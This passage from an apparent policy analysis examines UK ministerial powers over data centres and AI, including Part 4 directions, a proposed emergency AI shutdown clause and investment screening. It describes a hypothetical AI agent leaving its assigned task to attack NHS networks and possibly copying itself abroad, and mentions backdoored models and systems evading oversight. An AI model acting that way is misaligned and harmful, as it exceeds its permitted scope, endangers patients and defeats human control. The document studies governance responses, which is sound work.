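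The minister's position would be weaker without an intruder. If officials feared that the model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the risk to national security would be serious, but it would not obviously come from a compromised computer system or the threat of one. That gap is one argument for the separate proposal to give ministers an emergency shutdown power over AI. Clause 43 would fit much better if the model itself were breaking into other companies' networks, provided that the Bill covered the systems at risk.

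The hardest case is model weights, which either a direction or an information notice could in principle require a company to provide. The developer is the only company certain to have a readable copy, but under the original Bill it might not be possible to give the developer a direction, which would leave only the information notice.

Officials would usually have a better option than directing the developer to hand over the model's weights. If they found what looked like a stolen copy on a criminal's server, the developer could send them a cryptographic fingerprint of the original, a short code that would show whether the files matched. The August amendments would make a direction to hand over the weights even harder to justify, because they require a direction to aim at eliminating, reducing or mitigating the risk that prompted it.

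A minister might need the weights in one situation. If intruders had altered the model to behave differently when given a secret signal, and a power company relied on it, investigators might have to examine the altered files directly. They could perhaps do that on the cloud company's machines without taking a copy. Where the files ended up would matter, because clause 56 lets the minister share information obtained under Part 4 with GCHQ, other British public authorities and overseas authorities.

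### What Parliament would see

Clause 55 requires ministers to lay a copy of each direction before Parliament, whether it went to a company or a regulator. A minister can withhold the whole document if laying it would be contrary to the interests of national security, and can remove passages for the same reason or because publishing them might cause unreasonable commercial harm. The policy paper on directions to companies describes a broader power than the Bill does, because it treats commercial harm as a reason to withhold the entire document.

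In committee on 10 February 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked the minister to confirm that "somebody, or some mechanism of Parliament" could scrutinise directions even after redaction. Narayan said yes, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). On 19 February Narayan wrote a letter about laying directions before Parliament. On 24 February Spencer raised the exchange again as a point of order and asked the committee's chair for advice.

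The Bill supports his concern. If a minister withholds a direction, clause 55 does not require anyone to show it to a committee, not even the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see secret material. Ministers could choose to brief that committee, but Narayan's "yes" would then depend on their willingness. A simple amendment could require them to brief it.

Ministers would disclose somewhat more about vendor-related directions. Besides publishing notices, they would report each year on how many directions they had given, varied and cancelled, and on the kinds of services involved. Viscount Camrose, Lord Markham and Lord Holmes wanted the report to identify which directions came from the mandatory referral scheme and why ministers had given them. The government did not propose an equivalent annual report for clause 43, which would probably cover the most urgent and secret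 directions.

The Bill's five-yearly report on the legislation must also review any use of Part 4, but ministers could change its required contents through regulations. The Lords Delegated Powers Committee, which examines bills for excessive ministerial law-making powers, recommended removing that power, according to the explanation attached to an amendment from Lord Clement-Jones. The committee also recommended removing a power to change the procedure for issuing codes of practice.

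Both Houses would have to approve either kind of change, and ministers would have to consult before altering the report's contents. But it is hard to see why ministers need to be able to drop the review of their own national security powers without a new Act.

### Appeals and civil liberties

The Lords Constitution Committee objected to the lack of an appeal. A company fined for poor security under the ordinary cyber security rules can appeal to a tribunal. Part 4 provides no such right, although its fines can be larger. According to the policy paper, a company can instead seek judicial review of a direction or of any decision to enforce it.

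A judge in a judicial review would not normally ask whether the minister had made the best decision, and courts tend to give ministers considerable latitude on national security. Clement-Jones's amendment, which followed the committee's recommendation, would have given companies a full appeal to the Upper Tribunal within 28 days. The tribunal could have reduced or cancelled a fine, and the company would not have had to pay it while the appeal was pending. To protect secrets, the tribunal could have excluded the company from parts of the hearing and appointed somebody to represent the company's interests in those parts.

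The right of appeal would have been an improvement for a company facing a £50 million fine, but it covered fines and confirmation decisions, not the original direction. A company that thought a direction was wrong would still have had to seek judicial review, or disobey the direction before the tribunal could consider the case.

Civil liberties groups have opposed other secret orders. In 2025 Liberty and Privacy International challenged a reported order under the Investigatory Powers Act that would have made Apple give the authorities access to encrypted files in its cloud storage. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's own legal case secret, but the tribunal refused. Liberty, Privacy International and the Open Rights Group submitted evidence on the Bill in February 2026, according to UK Parliament's progress page.

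A direction under Part 4 could raise the same problem, since "modifying services" might in principle include weakening a cloud company's encryption. The government relies on the requirement that any order be necessary and proportionate. This test gives some protection, because weakening encryption would usually make a system easier to compromise, and a minister would struggle to present that as protecting it. But if the direction was secret, the cloud company's customers would not know there was anything to challenge. The company would have to bring the case itself, and it might prefer to stay on good terms with the government.

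## Powers over AI systems and the proposal for an emergency shutdown

Part 4 would let ministers give orders to companies, but it does not single out AI. During 2026 some MPs and peers argued that ministers also needed a specific power to switch off a dangerous AI system, or the data centre running it. The government resisted this in June, saying Part 4 was enough. In October it proposed a different power, to investigate AI incidents and test models.

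### What new clause 12 proposed

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the shutdown power in an amendment known as new clause 12, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). By 3 June, eleven other MPs had added their names: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

The clause provided that regulations under Part 3 of the Bill "may confer" the power on ministers. They would not have had it until those regulations were made, and a government that disliked the idea could have chosen not to make any.

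Once the regulations existed, the Secretary of State could have ordered the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that all of the following were true:

- There was a security or operational compromise of at least one relevant computer system.
- An AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" had caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the AI was acting autonomously.
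- The compromise posed a catastrophic risk.

The clause defined a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to Britain's defence, security or intelligence capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Sobel told MPs that this matched the high-impact threshold in the national risk register, the government's assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. The clause did not mention the register or give any figures for deaths or costs, which would have left much to the minister's judgement.

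The first condition is similar to the one in Part 4 and leaves the same gap. The minister could not have shut down a model merely because it might help someone make a biological weapon.

The second condition has a less obvious gap: it might not cover a model that its developer was still testing. The clause defined "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to providers of essential services. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) refers to several cases in which advanced models hacked organisations, including governments, during testing. If an unreleased model at the hypothetical site did the same, the minister might have had no power to stop it. This was probably an oversight, because the clause's rules on preparing for a shutdown did cover data centres used for training.

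### Preparation, enforcement and review

The regulations would have had to require operators of data centres that trained, deployed or ran AI to prepare for a shutdown. Operators would have needed to hold regular exercises and have suitable technical equipment and a secure channel for receiving the minister's orders. After a shutdown, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before restarting.

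Sobel expected the cost to be minimal, with a small upfront investment at a handful of data centres. But the clause applied to data centres used for AI without setting a minimum size, and a large share of Britain's sites probably run some AI for their customers. Ministers could have narrowed the duties in the regulations, and Sobel's low estimate depends on their doing so.

Failing to meet these requirements would have been an offence. If the minister reasonably believed that somebody had committed, was committing or might be about to commit the offence, the regulations could have let officials close the premises, turn off systems or take any other action necessary to control the risk.

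The offence covered the preparation requirements but did not expressly cover disobeying a shutdown order. An operator that installed the equipment and held every exercise, but then refused to switch anything off, might not have committed it. In that case, officials could not have used the power that depended on the offence to carry out the shutdown themselves. Ministers could perhaps have prevented this by making compliance with an order one of the requirements in the regulations.

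After officials stepped in, the minister would have had to give the company written reasons as soon as reasonably practicable and tell it about its right to apply to the High Court. The court could have confirmed, changed or cancelled the requirements, added new ones or ordered compensation. Sobel told MPs that any operator receiving a direction would have an immediate right to apply. But in the text, that right applies to direct intervention by officials, and a company that obeyed the order might have had to rely on ordinary judicial review.

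Parliament would have learned more than under Part 4. Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister would have had to lay a report before Parliament giving the reasons, and then take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The clause made no exception for national security. Without one, a mistaken shutdown would have been hard to hide, but a full account of, for example, how an AI system broke into a hospital's computers could also have helped somebody repeat the attack.

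Ministers would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies, including hostile uses of AI, autonomous cyber attacks and the development of systems that could escape human oversight, such as "superintelligent AI". Separate guidance would have set out how planning and licensing authorities should use their powers to help ensure that data centres complied.

### The Commons debate

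MPs discussed the clause on 16 June (Hansard, 2026). Sobel argued that the decision to shut down a data centre should belong to someone who puts national security and the public interest first. His concern is reasonable, since an operator that cut off its tenants could lose customers and face claims for breach of contract. Sobel also cited the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 as a precedent for giving ministers strong powers in an extreme emergency.

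His example of the harm was weaker. In 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, an NHS supplier, disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and cost at least £32.7 million. The disruption shows how much damage a failure at one supplier can do to hospitals, but he did not suggest that an AI system had carried out the attack or that shutting down a data centre would have stopped it.

Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, supported the clause, arguing that Britain could not currently switch off dangerous systems. She was worried about both present-day cyber attacks and superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human. She thought the government should have the power before it was needed, and compared the situation with social media, which ministers were now struggling to regulate a decade after it had needed attention.

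Narayan replied that Part 4 already dealt with the problem. A direction could, for instance, require a company to "cease using and isolate an AI model". He described the Part 4 powers as a backstop and encouraged the clause's supporters to work with the government on other ways to reduce the risks.

Sobel had already said he would not push the clause to a vote. He asked for a meeting with the minister instead, and Narayan agreed. UK Parliament recorded that MPs voted on three other amendments that day and rejected them all. They then gave the Bill its third reading without a vote. The Commons therefore sent the Bill to the Lords without a shutdown power, and MPs never voted on adding one.

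A more modest AI amendment also failed to get into the Bill. It would have required the NCSC to send relevant technical information to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours of receiving a report of an incident that materially involved machine learning, according to UK Parliament. The Bill already allows such sharing but does not require it. A fixed deadline would have been useful because the Institute's specialists may recognise an unusual pattern of behaviour that a cyber security team has not seen before.

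### The proposal returns in the Lords

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea in an amendment that peers were considering in September. It would have allowed the government to shut down dangerous AI systems, as well as data centres if national security was under threat. He called the powers a "vital safety net" for stopping "a runaway system" before it could compromise critical infrastructure (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*).

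Kelly's article also raises the objection that a kill switch is not enough while British firms depend so heavily on foreign technology. If ministers shut down an American model because it was attacking hospitals, the attack might stop, but other hospitals that used the same model to organise appointments would need another way to book patients that morning. An operator that relies on a single model therefore needs a fallback, whatever powers ministers have.

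### The October announcements

By autumn the government was taking the risk of runaway AI more seriously. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the country had to prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents behaved unexpectedly or went beyond their instructions (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). These agents can carry out a series of tasks with little human supervision. Narayan said that Britain could not rely solely on the companies developing them to assess and manage the risks.

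The first of the statement's two commitments on incidents was that the NCSC, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would plan the government's response if an agent caused serious harm. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) gave as the reason that such an incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

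The second commitment was to consider strengthening the Bill. Ministers would look at how companies could identify and report near misses, how to reduce AI-driven risk across organisations, and how investigators could understand AI incidents so that others could learn from them. The Cabinet Office said this included "loss of control", in which an autonomous system evades human oversight. Neither document proposed an emergency shutdown power.

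Narayan also extended a programme that uses AI to find weaknesses in the government's own software. Two pilots had found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. This work should make public services harder for both people and AI agents to attack. If it reaches hospitals, it may also do more for them in the near term than a shutdown power that ministers might never use, but the published results cover central government departments.

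The AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists, was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This testing depends on cooperation, and Narayan said that ministers had been working with AI companies and the US government to keep the Institute's pre-release access to the most powerful models. Any legal power to demand tests would be most useful if that cooperation broke down.

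The government also said it would explore using British hardware expertise to help verify AI companies' claims about how they develop and operate their systems. This could eventually help inspectors check hosted AI compute. At the invented site, for example, an inspector currently has no simple way to confirm what the developer's chips are doing without seeing its software.

### The government's AI clause

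The government tabled its amendment on 19 October, a week after the announcements. Telecompaper said the amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and stop them from happening again.

Smith (2026) described broader powers in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article opposing the clause. In Smith's account, the government would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their own models. It could impose sanctions on companies that did not comply.

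These descriptions are compatible. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems, investigators would want the developer's records of what the agent had been asked to do and what it did. They might also want the developer to rerun the model under controlled conditions to see whether it repeated the attack. The disagreement is about whether ministers would use the power only in such cases or to supervise AI development more generally.

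Testing would be the largest addition to the original Bill's powers. A regulator would struggle to use an information notice to demand a test of a model's general abilities, and a power written for AI incidents would give officials a firmer basis for demanding one.

The new clause's reach abroad is less of a departure, because the original Bill's information notices and critical supplier rules already extend to foreign companies, though its inspection powers do not. Even if the new clause removed that limit, British officials could not realistically inspect an office in San Francisco without the company's cooperation.

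Smith argued that an AI developer could become a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. This is possible if the energy company buys the model directly and relies on it heavily. Smith also included open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These fit the original test's requirement of direct supply less easily, because the developer may not know that the energy company has downloaded the model.

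Secondary legislation will supply much of the detail, after consultation with industry. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, quoted by Muncaster, said the success of mandatory incident reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the rules defined "frontier" AI and an incident. At the invented site, those choices could determine whether the AI developer had to report an agent that tried and failed to get into a hospital's network.

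Smith also criticised the timing. The government had introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, and according to the article, Monday 26 October would be the only real chance to scrutinise it. Narayan had promised on 12 October to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and operators, leaving little time to do so before the amendment appeared. The later consultation will help industry more than Parliament, because MPs and peers can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation.

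As of 6 December, the two Houses had not agreed on the Bill's final text, so neither the government's AI clause nor any emergency shutdown power was law. Government amendments at this stage usually succeed, so the AI clause will probably survive in some form.

### An AI agent attacks a hospital network

An emergency at the hypothetical 40 MW site shows the differences most clearly. Suppose an AI agent running on the chips that the US developer rents has been assigned to look for weaknesses in a software company's test system. At 2 a.m., it gets into the network of a large NHS trust and starts disabling servers, so doctors can no longer see patients' test results. By 6 a.m., the agent has reached two more trusts.

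The quickest solution needs no legal power. The trusts can disconnect their networks from the internet, the developer can stop the agent, and the cloud company can suspend the developer's account. Either company would have good commercial reasons to act at once if it accepted that the agent was responsible.

Establishing this could take longer than stopping the agent. Baker said companies were reporting break-ins by AI agents months after they happened, and gave the example of an OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal. She argued reporting rules would have little effect unless companies also monitored their agents. In the invented case, the trusts might see only that somebody was connecting from the cloud company's network, and spend hours looking for a human attacker.

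If the trusts identified the source by 7 a.m. but the cloud company disputed the evidence and refused to suspend its customer, a minister could direct it to do so under Part 4. The minister would first have to conclude that the attack created a risk to national security, which would be easier with three trusts affected and others at risk than with one trust offline for an hour. Consulting the company might take only a telephone call, so the direction could probably take effect the same morning.

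Narayan's explanation to MPs leaves some doubt about whether the minister could direct the cloud company. He referred to the compromise of regulated companies' own systems, but here the hospitals' systems are compromised and the cloud company's are working normally. The conditions in clause 43 refer more generally to a relevant system, which supports a direction to the cloud company. On the narrower reading, the minister could order the hospitals to disconnect but might not be able to order the cloud company to stop the agent.

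New clause 12 would have set a higher threshold, requiring the minister to have reasonable grounds to believe that large-scale disruption or harm was likely. An attack confined to one hospital might not have met it. Once an attack was spreading, a secure channel and rehearsed procedures could have allowed a shutdown within minutes.

The clause would have required the data centre operator to make those preparations. At this site, the operator is the colocation company, which could stop the agent only by cutting power to a whole hall, possibly one that also held another hospital's records. The minister could have ordered the shutdown of the AI system alone, but only the cloud company or the developer could have carried out that order, and neither would necessarily have had to prepare for it.

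The government's October clause would be useful mainly after the agent had stopped. Officials could investigate why it had left its assigned task, ask the developer to test the model for the same behaviour, and warn other operators. The table compares the options, assuming Parliament had passed each power and ministers had made any regulations needed.

| Option | Who decides | Company that would act | Likely speed | Likely result |
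|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary suspension | Cloud company or AI developer | The same company | Minutes, once it accepts the evidence | The agent stops at this site |
| Part 4 direction | A minister | Cloud company | Hours | The cloud company suspends the developer's account |
| New clause 12 | Secretary of State | Most likely the colocation company | Minutes, if rehearsed | A hall loses power |
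| October AI clause | Ministers or a regulator, depending on later rules | AI developer | Weeks or months | Officials learn what went wrong |

A Part 4 direction is the most precise way to compel somebody to stop the agent, and new clause 12 might have been the fastest. Either could fail if the agent had already started copies of itself on computers in another country.

### Whether ministers need a dedicated power

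Narayan's argument that Part 4 is enough is strong in the hospital case. Ministers would not have to wait for a catastrophe, and could order a company to suspend one account or isolate one model rather than shut down a building. A direction must also be necessary and proportionate. New clause 12 did not expressly require this of a shutdown order, although a court would probably have expected it.

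The case for something more rests on preparation, because Part 4 does not require rehearsals. A company that has never practised isolating a model may not know which machines to disconnect, or who has the authority to do it outside working hours. If AI incidents can develop as fast as the Cabinet Office expects, a legal power to give the order is of limited use when nobody is ready to carry it out.

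Ministers might be able to fix this without adopting all of new clause 12. The clause would have relied on the Part 3 power to make security regulations, which is in the Bill anyway. Regulations could perhaps require large cloud companies to keep an emergency contact, know how to isolate a customer's AI system and practise doing it once a year. That would put the duty on the company best able to stop an agent without cutting off other customers.

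A shutdown power over data centres themselves could still be useful, for example if a cloud company lost control of its own management software and cutting the power was the only reliable way to stop the system. Part 4 could probably support that order too, since a minister can require a company to disable facilities, but the minister would have to show that nothing less drastic would work. An operator attempting such a shutdown for the first time in an emergency would also put its equipment and its customers' data at serious risk.

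Industry reaction to the October announcements was divided. Muncaster quoted Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells login and identity software, who wanted the Bill to include kill switches and said everyone wanted a "big red button" for rogue agents. Baker welcomed the focus on detecting threats and reporting incidents but warned against heavy-handed regulation that would harm British competitiveness. Wainwright and Baker both work for companies that sell security products, so their support for more monitoring and control is unsurprising.

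### Whether regulation would delay access to AI models

Smith raised a broader objection. British firms depend on American and Chinese models because Britain has no developer of leading general-purpose models, and they need the best models to defend their systems. That same week, according to the article, OpenAI's tools had helped to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is used in 70% of websites. If the new clause made developers slower to release models in Britain, British companies could be less able to find such flaws in their own systems.

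The article cited *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, as evidence that regulation was already causing delays. The study examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK (about 26) and 11% in the EU (about 41).

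Regulation appears to have been the main cause. The researchers used public sources to look for the most likely explanation and tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation. They attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support. But the regulation was mostly data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data, and had nothing to do with emergency shutdowns or the investigation of cyber incidents.

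The delays also affected users less than the headline figure suggests. British users never had to wait for the model then ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it ranked highest, though developers there could use it through its programming interface from the start. Meta delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in the UK, the highest rate of the four companies.

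Delays generally became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, the researchers found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in either market. Smith's claim that regulatory friction "is already delaying" British access was therefore out of date for public releases, although the 7% figure was correct.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier. Companies had begun to offer some powerful models only to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. Muncaster also reported that the Trump administration had temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing such models. Dropping the British clause would not have prevented these restrictions.

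However, the research cannot show that the clause would be harmless. Its closest comparison is the EU's AI Act, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the Act had caused delays. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period, and the authorities could not enforce those rules until August 2026. Companies may react differently to a law that lets officials demand tests and punish refusal.

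How developers react will probably depend on the regulations. They would have little reason to keep a model out of Britain over a duty to cooperate after an agent has attacked a hospital, particularly if they could face similar questions elsewhere. But having to complete a new set of British tests before every release could cause real delays. Ministers might want some delay, since Narayan told AI companies in October, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

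## When ministers can call in a deal

The powers in the Bill depend on what a company does and how well it protects its systems, while those in the NSI Act depend on who acquires what. Ministers can therefore use the Act on a well-run data centre that has never had a security incident, but they must first call in the deal.

### The test for calling in a deal

Under section 1 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a minister can call in a deal if they reasonably suspect that it has given, or would give, somebody control of a company or asset, and that this change of control has created or may create a risk to national security. The power covers completed deals and those still being arranged or considered.

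Suspicion is a low standard, because the minister needs grounds for it but not proof. The minister also does not have to wait for a signed contract, and could probably call in the deal while the state fund was still negotiating for its 30% of the colocation company.

Before using the power, ministers had to publish a statement of how they expect to use it. The current version, the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* statement of May 2024, leaves "national security" undefined to keep the power flexible. It commits ministers to using the power solely to protect national security, so a minister could not properly call in a sale just to keep more data centres in British ownership. Ministers must take the statement into account, but it does not limit their power.

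The Act covers foreign companies that operate in the UK or supply people there. A British minister could therefore call in a deal in which one American company sold the cloud company at the invented site to another. But if the fund had held its 30% stake since 2015, a recent change in its behaviour would not be enough for the minister to call in that investment.

### Shares, votes and influence

A buyer gains control of a company if any of these things happens:

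- Its shareholding rises above 25%, rises above 50%, or reaches 75%.
- Its share of the votes crosses one of the same thresholds.
- It acquires enough votes to pass or block any class of shareholder resolution.
- It becomes able "materially to influence" the company's policy.

The fund's purchase crosses the first threshold. A later increase from 30% to 45% would not normally cross another, and it would not count as gaining material influence because the fund would already have it. Ministers might therefore have no second chance to intervene until the fund sought a majority, so they have good reason to examine the first purchase closely.

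A stake of exactly 25% does not cross the threshold, but a small stake can still bring material influence. In one example in the government's statement, an investor buys no more than 25% of an important energy supplier and gains the right to appoint a director. Ministers would probably call in that deal, even though the investor looks low-risk.

### Control of an asset

No percentage threshold applies to assets. A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest in it, or in relation to it, that lets them use it, use it more than before, or direct how others use it. Using an asset includes altering, selling or destroying it.

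This definition is much wider than ownership. A tenant can use a building, and a licensee can use software, without owning it, so the Act may cover the leases, equipment rental and software licences through which most companies get access to AI compute.

Land and goods outside the UK qualify only if they are used in connection with activities in the UK or to supply people there. The same condition applies to software, trade secrets and other valuable information, wherever it is held. The Act exempts most purchases by individuals for non-business purposes, but not purchases of land or of items on certain export control lists.

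### Time limits for completed deals

Ministers can call in a completed deal within six months of becoming aware of it, and no later than five years after it took place. They can call in each deal only once, unless false or misleading information materially affected their decision. In that case, they can reconsider the decision and have six months from discovering the problem to issue a new call-in notice.

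It is unclear when the six months begin if nobody notifies the government. The law firm Michelmores, in its *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, notes a suggestion that publicity on a company website or in the trade press might be enough to start the period. A company that wants certainty can write to the Investment Security Unit instead of relying on publicity.

Ministers can also call in deals completed between 12 November 2020 and the Act's commencement on 4 January 2022. If they learned of such a deal only after commencement, the five years run from 4 January 2022, so they must call it in no later than 3 January 2027.

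According to the government's statement, when ministers decide whether to call in a completed deal, they assess the risk at that time. For example, if a company leased a data hall in 2023 for ordinary office software and now uses it to train a powerful AI model, ministers could take the model into account, provided they learned of the lease within the past six months.

### How long an assessment takes

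The Act's timetable is in working days. Under the Act's *Part 2 Remedies*, the standard the minister must meet rises as the process continues.

| Stage | Maximum length | What the minister needs in order to start it |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a notification | 30 working days | An accepted notification |
| Initial assessment | 30 working days | Reasonable suspicion of a possible risk |
| Additional assessment | 45 working days | Reasonable belief that there is a risk, and a need for more time |
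| Voluntary extension | As agreed with the buyer | A finding that a risk is more likely than not, and a need for time to consider a final order |

Without an extension, the first three stages add up to 105 working days, or 21 weeks if there are no public holidays. The review period starts only when officials accept the notification, and they can reject one that leaves out necessary information. If ministers call in a deal that nobody notified, the process starts with the initial assessment.

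By the end of the assessment, the minister must either clear the deal or make a final order. The minister can make an order only if they find that the risk is more likely than not, and its terms must be necessary and proportionate.

Ministers called in 4.4% of reviewed notifications in 2025–26, almost the same proportion as in the previous two years, according to the defence think tank RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*.

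### Demands for information and interim orders

The minister can demand any information needed to carry out functions under the Act, if the demand is proportionate to the information's intended use. The minister can also require people to attend and give evidence. Neither power covers material that a court could not compel in civil proceedings, such as legally privileged advice.

During an assessment, these demands pause the time limit until the recipient complies or the response deadline passes. If officials gave the fund 20 working days to identify its ultimate investors and it took all 20 days, the assessment could finish about four weeks later than it otherwise would.

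These demands have a narrower reach abroad than the Bill's information notices. Under the NSI Act, a recipient outside the UK must be a British national, a UK resident, a UK-registered body, a business operating in the UK, or the buyer in a deal for a UK company or for an asset located or used in the UK. The state fund qualifies because it is the buyer. The US AI developer has no part in that deal, so it qualifies only if it operates a business in the UK. Running a model on chips rented in the UK might count as doing so, but the Act does not settle this.

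A minister can also make an interim order to stop the parties from making the assessment pointless. The order can require them to take or avoid particular actions, where this is necessary and proportionate to prevent, reverse or limit such "pre-emptive action". For example, the minister could stop the fund from appointing directors or seeing the colocation company's list of tenants, and could appoint somebody to supervise the company's compliance.

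The minister can make an interim order only after calling in the deal. The parties can lawfully complete the transaction during the 30 working days officials spend reviewing a voluntary notification. This delay could matter a great deal for model weights, which a buyer can copy in hours, though it matters little for a building, which will still be there afterwards. A minister worried about the weights being copied would therefore need to call in the deal immediately.

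### Compulsory and voluntary notification

The duty to notify applies if a buyer crosses one of the share or vote thresholds in a company that carries on a listed activity in the UK, or gains enough votes to pass or block the company's resolutions. Gaining material influence alone does not trigger the duty. Ministers could extend it to assets through regulations but have not done so.

Completing a notifiable deal without approval is a criminal offence, as the law firm Reed Smith points out. The purchase is also void, so the state fund could pay for its shares and take its board seats without legally acquiring anything.

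Once the minister learns of a void purchase, they have six months to call it in or validate it retrospectively. The five-year limit does not apply. Anyone materially affected, such as a bank that lent money against the shares, can ask the minister to validate the purchase.

For other deals, the buyer, the seller or the company concerned can notify voluntarily. They usually do so for certainty, because a decision to take no further action normally ends the matter. A buyer with little to worry about may choose not to notify, to save time, but ministers could then call in the deal later.

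### Data infrastructure, AI and hardware definitions now in force

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* regulations define the 17 sensitive sectors. Three are particularly relevant to hosted AI compute, but none covers every company that owns a data centre or AI chips.

*Schedule 9 Data infrastructure* depends on what the infrastructure is for. It covers physical or virtual infrastructure that does one of the following:

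- stores, processes or transmits data for a listed public authority, under a contract with that authority or a subcontract
- lets public telecoms networks or services exchange data, if no provider of those networks or services owns it
- links public telecoms networks to networks that use submarine cables

The schedule applies to companies that own, operate or manage this infrastructure, and to those that manage "facilities where relevant data infrastructure is located". It also covers some engineers with physical access, companies with administrative access, and developers of software that controls such access.

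The list of authorities includes HM Revenue and Customs, the Bank of England, GCHQ and NHS England, but not individual NHS trusts or local councils. A data centre could therefore hold the records of several large hospitals without meeting this part of the definition.

Suppose the cloud company at the invented site stores tax records under a contract with HM Revenue and Customs. The colocation company manages the building where those records are kept, so it appears to be covered. But the definition also refers to the contracts of "the qualifying entity", which seems to mean the company whose shares are for sale. On that reading, the colocation company would be covered only if it had its own contract with the tax authority or had been notified that it was a subcontractor. It could also argue that it supplies space and electricity and does not itself store or process data.

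Many colocation sites have a room where telecoms companies connect their networks, which might settle the question more easily. If no telecoms company owned the connection equipment, the colocation company would be managing a facility that contained relevant infrastructure, whoever its other tenants were.

*Schedule 3 Artificial intelligence* covers AI research and the development of products that use AI, but only for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. It clearly covers a developer that trains a model to find software flaws, but probably not a company that makes only a writing assistant. General-purpose models are harder to classify because the same model can find flaws and help with writing, and whether it is covered may depend on what the developer intended it for.

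The computing hardware schedule names graphics processors and specialist AI processors, but it mainly covers companies that own or exploit chip designs, or that manufacture or package chips. It does not list owning chips or renting them out. A cloud company could still be covered if it designs its own processors or provides a service to manage "roots of trust", the components that other security checks rely on.

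### The plan to add data centres

On 22 July 2025 the government proposed simplifying and greatly widening the data infrastructure definition. According to Orrick's *UK Government Launches Consultation on Proposed Reforms to the NSIA Regime* (2025), the proposal would add data centres operated by third parties and certain cloud and managed service providers. A company's contracts with public authorities would no longer determine whether its data centre came under this schedule. A separate schedule for critical government suppliers would cover some of those contracts.

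The consultation closed on 14 October. Of the 41 responses, 16 discussed data infrastructure. Most of these welcomed the changes, but several asked for a threshold to exclude data centres that posed little risk to national security. The law firm Irwin Mitchell, in its *Response to the Consultation on the National Security and Investment (NSI) Regime*, welcomed the removal of companies' internal IT systems from the definition but complained that several sectors would remain too broad.

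The UK Government rejected the threshold in its March 2026 response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). It argued that a threshold could exclude small sites that were critical to a particular service, and could let one buyer collect many small data centres without ever having to notify. The Bill, by contrast, generally applies from 1 MW. A buyer taking 30% of a company with a single 0.5 MW colocation site would therefore need approval, although the Bill would not automatically regulate the site.

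The argument about small, critical sites is the better of the two, since a site's size is a poor guide to whose data it holds. The government could have used a cumulative threshold to deal with the risk of one buyer collecting many sites. The same response adopts one for energy, where notification will depend on a group's total generating capacity, in steps of 500 MW. Without any threshold, officials will spend some time on harmless purchases of very small operators. The government admitted that it was hard to predict how many extra notifications the change would produce.

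The proposed AI definition drew 25 responses. Some respondents wanted a threshold based on computing power, which would have concentrated scrutiny on developers of the largest models. The government's list of revisions does not include one. Instead, the government focused the definition on companies that create or modify AI systems and excluded those that use AI licensed from a third party. A bank using a bought-in chatbot would be outside the definition, while the AI developer at the invented site would probably be inside it if the developer did the relevant work in Britain. Computing hardware would move into a new semiconductor schedule.

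Darren Jones, the minister then deciding cases under the Act, said he intended to put the necessary regulations before Parliament later in 2026. Both Houses had to approve the 2021 regulations in draft, and the new ones should need the same approval. The law firm Katten's summary, *UK National Security and Investment Act* (2026), confirms that the existing definitions apply until the new regulations take effect.

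As of 6 December 2026, no amending regulations appear to be in force, so buying a stake in a data centre operator does not automatically require notification. RUSI still described the changes as "subject to secondary legislation" in late September, and the government's guidance page on the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* listed 17 mandatory areas in October. If the fund completes its purchase before the change, whether it has to notify will depend on the present definition.

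### The three risk factors and CNI status

The government's statement describes three factors that ministers consider together when deciding whether to call in a deal.

**Target risk** concerns what the company or asset does and what somebody could use it for. At the 40 MW site, officials would want to know whose data the building holds, which services depend on it and whether the AI developer's model has military uses. They may also consider what is nearby.

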